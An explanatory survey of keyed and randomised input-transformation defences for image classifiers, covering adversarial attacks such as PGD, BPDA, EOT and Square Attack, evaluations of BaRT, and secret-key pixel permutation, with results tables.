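# Cryptography-inspired input transformations as defences for neural network classifiers

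## Adversarial examples, secret keys and the attacks used to test a defence

Cryptography-inspired input transformations defend neural network classifiers, which sort images, files or other inputs into a fixed set of classes, by scrambling each input before the classifier processes it. The scrambling may shuffle an image's pixels, flip some of their values or re-encode the whole image, and its exact form depends on fresh random numbers or a secret key. The owner trains the classifier on scrambled inputs so that it can still recognise them. The reasoning is that an attacker who cannot reproduce the scrambling should be unable to fool the classifier.

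An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, illustrate this with a photograph of a cat. A network labelled the original "tabby" with a probability of about 48%, but after they added a little noise, it labelled the cat "mosquito net" with a probability of 99.99%.

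To make this exact, write f for the classifier, x for the input and y for its true class. A loss function L gives a number that is small when the classifier's output fits y and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The attacker tries to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

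and succeeds if f puts x + δ in any class other than y. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars ‖ ‖ stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value; the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. That lets the attacker move each of an image's 3,072 colour values by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the customary budget is 4/255.

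(Real attackers don't have to respect any such budget, since a change of camera angle or lighting can also fool a classifier. AprilPyone and Kiya concede this, but think it almost certain that a model which fails under small bounded changes will fail in the real world too.)

### Projected gradient descent

The most common way to attack this maximisation problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per input value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. (PGD therefore climbs the loss, despite its name.) Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update rule, which for the L-infinity norm is

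xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient there. The attacker then changes each input value by a fixed step α, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. The projection, Proj, clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker repeats the gradient computation, step and projection, often a hundred times or more.

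A toy classifier with three inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Let its score be s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ + 0.1, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", and let the loss for a true cat be log(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input (0.50, 0.40, 0.30) has a score of 0.30, which means "cat", and a loss of 0.55. The attack starts from this input for simplicity, with a limit of ε = 0.03 on the change to each value and a step size of α = 0.02. The gradient of the loss is about (−1.70, 2.55, −0.85), with signs (−, +, −), so the first step leads to (0.48, 0.42, 0.28). The score falls to 0.06 and the loss rises to 0.66, but the answer is still "cat". A second full step would reach (0.46, 0.44, 0.26), which differs from the original by 0.04 in every value and so exceeds the limit. The projection moves it back to (0.47, 0.43, 0.27), where the score is −0.06 and the classifier answers "dog".

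No value changed by more than 0.03, but the score changed by 0.36 because all three changes pushed it in the same direction. In an image, thousands of changes can add up this way. The gradient of a real network, unlike that of the toy model, varies with the input, so the attacker has to recompute it at every step.

Researchers run such an attack over a whole test set and report accuracy or the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate usually counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. If clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 60%, the attack success rate is 30 out of 90, or a third. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness because a better attack with the same budget could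 lower it.

### Attacks without the model's gradient

PGD uses the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. An attacker without this access can try a transfer attack, which involves training or obtaining a surrogate model, computing adversarial examples on it, and submitting them to the target. This works surprisingly often. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 that the same small perturbation can fool different models trained on similar data. If the defence uses a secret key, the natural surrogate is a copy of the defended classifier that the attacker trains with their own key.

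A query attack uses only the target's answers to chosen inputs. The standard example is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020. The attacker first overlays the image with vertical stripes of +ε or −ε, the largest change allowed. The attacker then picks a square patch at random, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and submits the result. If the returned class scores show a higher loss, the attacker keeps the patch, and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink as the search proceeds. The search uses no gradients, only trial and error with thousands of queries. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) allowed Square Attack 10,000 evaluations and ten restarts when they tested their own keyed defence in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*.

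AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks so that results from different papers are comparable. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the class, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. However, the suite is fixed, and most of its attacks depend on gradients.

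### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EOT

A defence can defeat gradient attacks without making the classifier any more robust. Suppose the first layer rounds every input to two decimal places. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD has no direction to move in, even though all the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers say such a defence obfuscates gradients, whether the gradient vanishes, explodes, varies at random or points in an unhelpful direction. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, warns that his own defence raises this problem, because it contains a discrete choice that a tiny change of input can flip, and that a naive evaluation would give a false sense of security.

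An older defence, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how much robustness can be overestimated. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that small changes to the input make the predictions change abruptly. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, one such network has 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 7.40% once the evaluators add 30 restarts of Square Attack and a further PGD run. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

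The first of two general remedies, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards and swaps in a smooth stand-in only when computing gradients. For the rounding layer, the stand-in can be the identity function, g(x) = x, since rounding barely changes its input. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the identity function also often works for defences that try to remove noise from an image.

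BPDA still changes results near the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an operator added to models that are already robust. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, but according to RobustBench, PGD with BPDA cut the figure to 73.10%, below the original 73.71%.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the classifier draws a random number r for each input, a gradient from one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages over n draws:

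∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f_rⱼ(x), for j = 1, …, n.

Averaging the gradient over n random draws gives a direction that fools the classifier on typical draws, but takes n times the computation. RobustBench's leaderboard excludes randomised models and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Its maintainers say such defences often only make gradient attacks harder, but they make an exception for those with a provable guarantee.

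Both remedies require the attacker to run the transformation forwards, or at least to sample from it. Rusu and colleagues note that when an attacker has to approximate the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack becomes much weaker or fails outright. Withholding the forward pass is exactly what a secret key is for. (Their answer, parametric bypass approximation or PBA, is to learn a substitute for the unknown transformation by training it in front of the frozen classifier.)

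An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. In 2017 hardly anyone who proposed a defence tried one, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning conferences, although almost all had come with adaptive evaluations. They used known techniques but fitted them more carefully to each defence, and they concluded that nobody can automate this fitting. A good score under an automated attack such as AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that an unusual defence works, such as one that scrambles inputs with a secret key.

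### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can query and may change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights.

Papers on keyed defences use "white-box" in a narrower sense, for an attacker who has everything except the key. AprilPyone and Kiya's white-box attacker has the model's weights and the algorithm, and runs PGD through the defence with a guessed key. Rusu and colleagues give their attacker the architecture, the training data, the weights and every detail of the transformation except the key, a 64-bit integer. Neither attacker is white-box under the definition used by Tramèr and colleagues, which includes "any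 necessary additional information". "White-box" figures for keyed defences and for ordinary robust models therefore come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

AprilPyone and Kiya justify the usage by analogy with cryptography, where a small secret is legitimate if its owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it. The analogy is a little weak on replacement, because changing the key in their design means retraining the model. They also assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. That is a strong assumption for any service that accepts images from the public and holds the key itself, because every answer it returns is such an output.

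### Keys, pseudorandom permutations and reductions

The keyed threat model follows the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Algorithms leak and are hard to replace once many people use them, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it quickly. In a keyed transformation, the algorithm is therefore public, and the secret key determines which of the transformation's many possible forms is used.

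The key space is the set of all possible keys. A 64-bit key has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and an attacker trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Each further bit doubles the time. But the size of the key space determines only how long guessing takes, and other attacks can be much faster. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is far more than 2⁶⁴. People can still solve such ciphers by hand by counting letters, because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces.

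A modern cipher therefore needs more than a large key space. AES, the most widely used cipher, maps each 128-bit block to another 128-bit block, and anyone with the key can reverse the mapping. Cryptographers believe that AES is a pseudorandom permutation, meaning a keyed invertible function that no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish from a random permutation. In the test for this property, a player gets a sealed box that contains either the cipher with a random key or a permutation chosen at random from all permutations of the possible blocks. The player can submit any blocks and see the outputs, then must say which of the two the box contains. The cipher passes if no efficient player does noticeably better than a coin toss.

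"Permutation" here means a rearrangement of all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, not of the pixels within an image. Pixel shuffling with a secret key fails the test after one query, because an all-black image stays all black under every key, while a truly random permutation of all possible images would almost certainly turn it into a different image.

A security reduction is a proof that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some problem that people already believe to be hard. Suppose that Alice encrypts a one-block message by taking the bitwise exclusive-or of the message and the cipher's output on the all-zeros block, and that she uses the key only once. Suppose an eavesdropper who sees the encryption of one of two known messages can tell which it was 60% of the time. The player in the box game can then toss a coin to choose one of the two messages, encrypt it with the box's output on the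 all-zeros block, and answer "cipher" whenever the eavesdropper is right. If the box holds a random permutation, the encrypted message is uniformly random and the eavesdropper is right half the time. If it holds the cipher, the eavesdropper is right 60% of the time. The player therefore does better than guessing, which means the cipher is not pseudorandom. So if the cipher is pseudorandom, no such eavesdropper exists.

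The counterpart for a classifier would be a proof that any efficient way to find adversarial examples gives an efficient way to break the cipher. Using a cipher in the design does not prove this.

### Two aims for a defence

Rusu and colleagues sort defences by two design aims. The first is to keep the classifier's decisions unchanged under any perturbation within the budget, so that no adversarial example exists near a typical input. The second is to make finding an adversarial example take more resources than an attacker has, even if such examples exist.

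Adversarial training pursues the aim of having no adversarial examples nearby. Its objective, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it, puts the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

minimise over θ the sum over training pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Certified defences have the same aim and add a proof: for a given input they compute a radius within which no change can alter the predicted class, whatever the attack. The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it covers the predicted class, right or wrong, so an image that someone has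 already attacked can carry a certificate too.

Keyed transformations aim to make adversarial examples computationally too hard to find. They need not remove the adversarial examples, and the defence depends entirely on the attacker not knowing the key. Garg and colleagues gave theoretical support for this aim in 2020, arguing that robustness can rest on computational hardness, as encryption does. Rusu and colleagues added two years later that building such a classifier for a task like image recognition was still an open problem. These defences are difficult to test because, when an attack fails, the robust accuracy looks the same whether there were no adversarial examples to find, finding them required too much computation, or the researchers searched badly.

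### The standard of comparison

A keyed defence has to compete with adversarial training, which has improved considerably. On CIFAR-10, the top entry on RobustBench is a model by Bartoldson and colleagues, who added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher robust accuracy for a model that is not on the leaderboard. On ImageNet, the strongest result appears to be from Wang, Li and colleagues, who trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images.

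These records are not new. In July 2026, Bunzel reported in *VanillaBench* that the latest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. More recent work has tended to improve smaller networks. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves a mid-sized network on ImageNet. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

| Data set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
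|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training, no defence (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson's model (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 (*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*) | 76.86% | 55.53% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top RobustBench model, MeanSparse Swin-L (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
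| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The MeanSparse figure for ImageNet may be a little high, given what BPDA did to the same operator on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite. It also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the budgets above. The best undefended models of any kind reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Much of the appeal of keyed transformations is that their designers hope to keep clean accuracy close to that of an undefended network. To improve on existing defences on CIFAR-10, a keyed transformation would also need more than about 75% robust accuracy against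 attacks adapted to it.

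## Drawing a new random transformation for every image

The simplest way to scramble inputs needs no key. The classifier's owner chooses a set of transformations, and the software picks one at random for each image. An attacker can know this whole procedure in advance, but not which transformation the software will pick.

### Resizing, padding and cropping

In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed resizing a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placing it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame padded with zeros. This gives about 12,500 possible results for each image. The defence had come second in a robustness competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, but Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that its designers had not tested it against an attacker who knew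 the transformations.

Guo and colleagues, in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018), tried JPEG compression, coarser colours, smoothing, and rebuilding the image from small patches. They attributed the strength of their best methods to randomness and the lack of a usable gradient. They also tried cutting 30 random 90-by-90-pixel patches from the image, classifying each one and taking a majority vote.

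Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of both the resizing and the cropping defence to 0% within months. Their attacks used expectation over transformation (EOT), with 1,000 gradient steps and an average over 30 random draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that the attacks needed only one draw per step. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the classifier on every image in 200 steps against resizing and padding, and on 99.0% of images in 1,000 smaller steps against cropping.

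### Barrage of Random Transforms

If one random transformation is too weak, a designer can stack many. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, did this with 25 transformations, each of which they could defeat individually. Their defence, BaRT, has ten groups of transformations: reducing colour precision, JPEG compression, swirling, adding noise, perturbing the image's Fourier transform (its description as a sum of waves), zooming, shifting colours, changing contrast, mixing towards grey, and denoising. For each image, the software picks up to ten transformations and applies them in a random order with random parameters. For example, the JPEG quality setting varies between 55 and 95, and the swirl has a random centre, radius and strength. Ten transformations can be applied in 3,628,800 orders, before counting the parameters.

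Raff and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise ImageNet photographs after this treatment. They attacked it with PGD, using EOT to handle the randomness and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the transformations without a usable gradient. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an account by members of the team, the undefended network had 76% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 65% with either five or ten transformations, while robust accuracy was 16% with five and 36% with ten. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, never succeeded against ten transformations.

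The team described this as a 24-fold improvement over an adversarially trained network with 1.5% robust accuracy. At the time, adversarial training did not seem to work on ImageNet, but it has since passed 70% robust accuracy there at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

NVIDIA also compares BaRT to cryptography, where a defender only has to make an attack take too much computation to attempt. Running all the team's attacks took almost a year of computing on one of NVIDIA's DGX machines. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, with almost no extra work for the owner. More randomness in BaRT, however, makes the owner's classifier less accurate, and the attacker can counter the randomness by averaging.

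### How averaging recovers the gradient

An attacker who knows the transformations and their probabilities doesn't need to predict the draw, because they can run the transformations as often as they like and search for a perturbation that works on most draws.

Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to one colour value in an image has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 over all possible draws. A single draw is mostly noise. The average of n independent draws has a standard error of 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of draws halves the error. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.2·√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

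| Draws per step | Standard error | Chance of the right sign | Rise in loss, compared with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 57.9% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 65.5% | 31% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 84.1% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 97.7% | 95% |

The last column assumes that every colour value has an average gradient of the same size, so each wrong sign cancels one right sign. If the designer doubled the noise, the attacker would need four times as many draws to get the same result.

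The first row may also explain why PGD without averaging beat the older defences. A step based on one draw still raises the loss a little, and over many small steps the errors largely cancel and the useful part accumulates. Gao and colleagues found that EOT starts to help only when a defence is very random. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and gave a targeted attack 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

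The defender also averages over draws, because a service that gives a different answer each time isn't very useful. A highly randomised classifier typically takes a vote over many draws, sometimes 500 or more. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that although each draw is random, the expected output over all draws is a deterministic function of the image. An attacker who estimates this function well enough is in effect attacking a fixed classifier. The paper recommends judging randomised defences on this expected output and using enough draws to estimate it accurately. Attackers and defenders had typically used only 10 to 30 draws.

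### Why BaRT's own test was too weak

The attack on BaRT averaged 40 draws per step. *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* (Sitawarin, 2022) describes it as the state of the art at the time. The attack's weak part was BPDA, for which Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation. They took gradients through these imitations even where the real transformation had a usable gradient.

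Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its code and weights were not public. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it reached 88.1% accuracy on clean images. They then ran the same 40-step attack with different ways of computing the gradient, at a budget of 16/255.

| Gradient used in the attack | Robust accuracy of the rebuilt BaRT |
|---|---|
| Trained imitations for most transformations (BPDA) | 52.3% |
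| Every transformation treated as if it left the image unchanged | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, trained imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

So the attack did worse with the trained imitations than when it ignored the transformations on the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network cannot learn a crop that moves pixels much further than that. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but the attack gave them images that other transformations had already altered. And because the attack multiplies the gradients of all the transformations together, one bad imitation can spoil the whole product.

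The results on Imagenette also weaken another piece of evidence for BaRT. Raff and colleagues found that with ten transformations, successive PGD steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.016, compared with 0.28 for the undefended network. They concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations of transformations. But noisy or wrong gradients would produce the same pattern, and the Imagenette results make that the more likely explanation.

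### The stronger attack

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the best random defence they could, to rule out badly chosen settings as the reason BaRT failed. They started from 33 transformations and replaced those without a usable gradient with smooth versions. They tuned the probability and strength of each by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that trains and attacks a new model at every trial.

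Their attack on this defence differs from standard EOT in three ways:

- It averages the network's raw class scores over the draws first, and then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the right one. Standard EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses, which gives noisier gradients.
- It halves the part of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks, which favours the shortcuts around them. Other researchers had developed this trick for transfer attacks. It helps here because a perturbation computed on some draws has to carry over to draws the attacker hasn't seen.
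- It adds momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. The attack combines several momentum terms that forget the past at different rates, since a single rate needed careful tuning.

On Imagenette, standard EOT reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%, and the new attack reduced it to 6.3%. Each change in the new attack helped lower accuracy. Accuracy stopped falling at 23% with the new momentum but the old loss, and at 51% with the new loss and the residual-block change but no momentum. AutoAttack, the standard attack suite, left accuracy at 85.5% even with EOT added. Most of its attacks stop at the first wrong answer, but a random classifier may classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

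An evaluator who used only AutoAttack or standard EOT would therefore have reported that the model was extremely robust. The 6.3% is for the tuned defence. The lowest figure for BaRT itself on Imagenette is the 25.2% above, from a weaker attack of only 40 steps.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried adversarial training on top of the random transformations, using 50 steps of the new attack to make each training example. (The budgets were 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.)

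| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training alone (Madry and colleagues) | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| Adversarial training alone (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

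The combination produced the large gain in robustness claimed in the paper's abstract only on CIFAR-10. Even there, adversarial training did better without the random transformations. The problem is probably that 50 steps are too few. The new attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off, and training against an attack that long would take far too much computation.

### Other tests of BaRT

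*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 29% for BaRT on CIFAR-10 as evidence that BaRT is one of the few defences to hold up against tailored attacks. The figure appears to be the 29.9% in the table above, which Sitawarin and colleagues measured on their own tuned defence. Plain adversarial training scored well above this in the same experiments.

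Rathbun and colleagues tested the original BaRT on CIFAR-10 with an attack that combines EOT and momentum. At a budget of about 8/255, robust accuracy was 3.4% with one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. The last figure is probably much too high, because the attack took only ten steps of ten draws each to limit computation. Attacking the ten-transformation version directly was also barely more effective than reusing adversarial examples made for the five-transformation version, which left it with 44.4% accuracy.

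All these attackers had the network's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested BaRT and eight other defences against an attacker without the weights. This attacker asks the defended classifier to label some or all of the training images, trains a surrogate model on those labels and uses the surrogate for a transfer attack, without ever having to run the random transformations.

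BaRT helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the full training set, with every version at least 12 percentage points more accurate on adversarial images than an undefended network. Against attackers with less data, most versions did about as well as no defence, and the ten-transformation version usually did worse. Even without an attack, that version classified only about 48% of images correctly, more than 40 points below the undefended network. (Rathbun and colleagues later reached 92.5% clean accuracy with ten transformations, using larger networks pre-trained on more data.) BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where it was one of only two defences to gain more than 25 points. Using six transformations there lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, and using eight gave no more protection than four or six.

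### Invariance against robustness

Gao and colleagues offer a more general reason why these defences fail. Write t_θ for the transformation with random parameters θ, and F for the classifier. The classifier is invariant to the transformations if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every image x.

Random transformations reduce accuracy, so the designer trains the network on transformed images until it learns to ignore the transformations. But a perfectly invariant classifier would give the same answers with or without them, so they could not protect it.

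*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* analyses a toy problem in which each input is a single number. Inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs of class −1 follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The best classifier outputs the sign of the input, and the attacker may shift the input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number, also with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, before classification. The figures follow from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

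| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still right after the attack, among inputs right before it | Right both before and after, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier retrained on the shifted inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column shows what Gao and colleagues call robust accuracy. It rises when the defence is added and falls again as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. They prove that, in this setting, any gain in invariance on the way to full accuracy reduces robustness.

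Even at its best, the defence does not improve robust accuracy, which is usually measured over all inputs. The classifier gets more inputs wrong before the attack, so the attacker has fewer correct answers to change. With a smaller budget of 0.5, the same formulas give 69.1% in the last column without the defence, 60.9% with the random number and 63.8% after retraining, so the randomness lowers robust accuracy.

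One-dimensional normal distributions are a long way from photographs, but the experiments on Imagenette point the same way. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to a network that had never seen them, and then fine-tuned it on transformed images for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Clean accuracy recovered to more than 90%, and the success rate of the same attack rose to nearly 100%. For added Gaussian noise the effect was similar but weaker. The theorem doesn't rule out every use of randomness, and Gao and colleagues suggest choosing at random between independent ways of solving the task, so that one perturbation has to beat them all. (A random ensemble of models with different secret keys is a similar bet.)

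Randomness can make a query attack harder, because the attacker can't easily tell whether a change in the output came from the latest modification or from a new draw. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of their work for a wider audience, Gao and colleagues report no evidence that it helps against attackers with full access. Their one exception is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise and takes a vote to certify a prediction. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded from the defences they broke in 2020 that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for it.

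*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies the same objection to files. It acknowledges that a mixture of preprocessing pipelines can help, but an attacker can approximate them because only a few kinds of preprocessing are in common use. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key instead.

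## Permuting pixels and flipping signs with a secret key

An attacker can defeat a random transformation by averaging, because they can draw from the same distribution as the owner. With a secret key, the owner draws one transformation and applies it to every image. The network then has to learn only one scrambling, and the attacker doesn't know which one it is.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) of the University of Geneva brought Kerckhoffs's principle into this field in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. They objected that in most earlier defences the attacker knew as much as the defender, or could easily learn it, and they proposed publishing everything except a key. Earlier that year, Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) had proposed the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against in *Blind Pre-Processing*, which hides the preprocessing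 function itself inside circuits whose layout doesn't reveal what they compute.

### One permutation for the whole image

In the 2018 design, the key selects a permutation P of all the pixels in an image. The software applies P to every image before the network f processes it, in both training and use, so the keyed classifier is g(x) = f(Px).

The attacker knows the algorithm, the network's architecture and the training and test data, and can submit any image and see the classifier's output. The attacker doesn't know the key and can't see the system's internal values, including the scrambled image. This attacker is weaker than the one AprilPyone and Kiya later assumed, who has the network's weights, but stronger in one respect, because the classifier uses the correct key when it processes the attacker's images.

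The 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image have about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders, so nobody will guess the right one. But as Taran and colleagues concede, an attacker who saw the scrambled images could easily find the key. Two images would be enough. With 256 grey levels, a pair of images can give each of the 784 positions its own pair of values, and the attacker can then look up where each pair ended up. The attacker could also train a differentiable substitute for the scrambling step, which the Geneva group calls a "bypass". They assumed that hiding the scrambled images prevents this. (Parametric bypass approximation, the later attack by Rusu and colleagues, trains a bypass without those images but needs the classifier's weights.)

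They also recommended a different key for each classifier, so that every self-driving car, for example, would have its own. Each car would then need a separately trained network.

Taran and colleagues tested the design on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, using the first 1,000 test images of each. Their main attack was by Carlini and Wagner (C&W). It has no fixed perturbation budget and searches for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer, by minimising

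‖δ‖ₚ + c · h(x + δ),

where c is a constant and h drops to zero or below only when the network gives that answer. The attack has versions for the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the L0 "norm", which counts the changed pixels. The table shows the share of images each classifier got wrong.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, permuted | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
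| None | 1.00% | 3.00% | 7.50% | 11.50% |
| C&W, L2 | 100.00% | 8.64% | 100.00% | 12.12% |
| C&W, L0 | 100.00% | 14.53% | 100.00% | 13.48% |
| C&W, L-infinity | 99.99% | 12.24% | 99.90% | 12.55% |

On a different network, the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single large step of PGD, raised the permuted classifier's error to 18.0% on MNIST and 27.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92.1% and 60.6% for the undefended classifier.

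Both attacks need gradients, and the Geneva group seems to have computed them on the undefended network and then submitted the same images to the defended one. If so, the results only show how well adversarial examples transfer from a network that was never trained on permuted images. Under the group's threat model, an attacker could also, for example, train a network on images permuted with a different key or query the real classifier.

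Permuting the whole image also greatly reduces accuracy on harder images. A ResNet-18 that AprilPyone and Kiya trained on permuted CIFAR-10 images reached 65.16% clean accuracy, about 30 points below the same network without a defence. PGD with a guessed key lowered this only to 62.63% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, accuracy was 9.99%, compared with 73.70% without a defence, and they dropped the method from their ImageNet comparison. They blame the low accuracy on the loss of spatial information.

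### Why the adversarial examples stay just as close

The Lp size of a perturbation d is (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). A permutation changes only the order of the terms in this sum, and a sign flip disappears when the absolute value is taken. So if P permutes values, flips signs or does both,

‖Px′ − Px‖ₚ = ‖P(x′ − x)‖ₚ = ‖x′ − x‖ₚ.

The same is true of the L-infinity norm, because the largest change is still the largest, and of the number of changed pixels.

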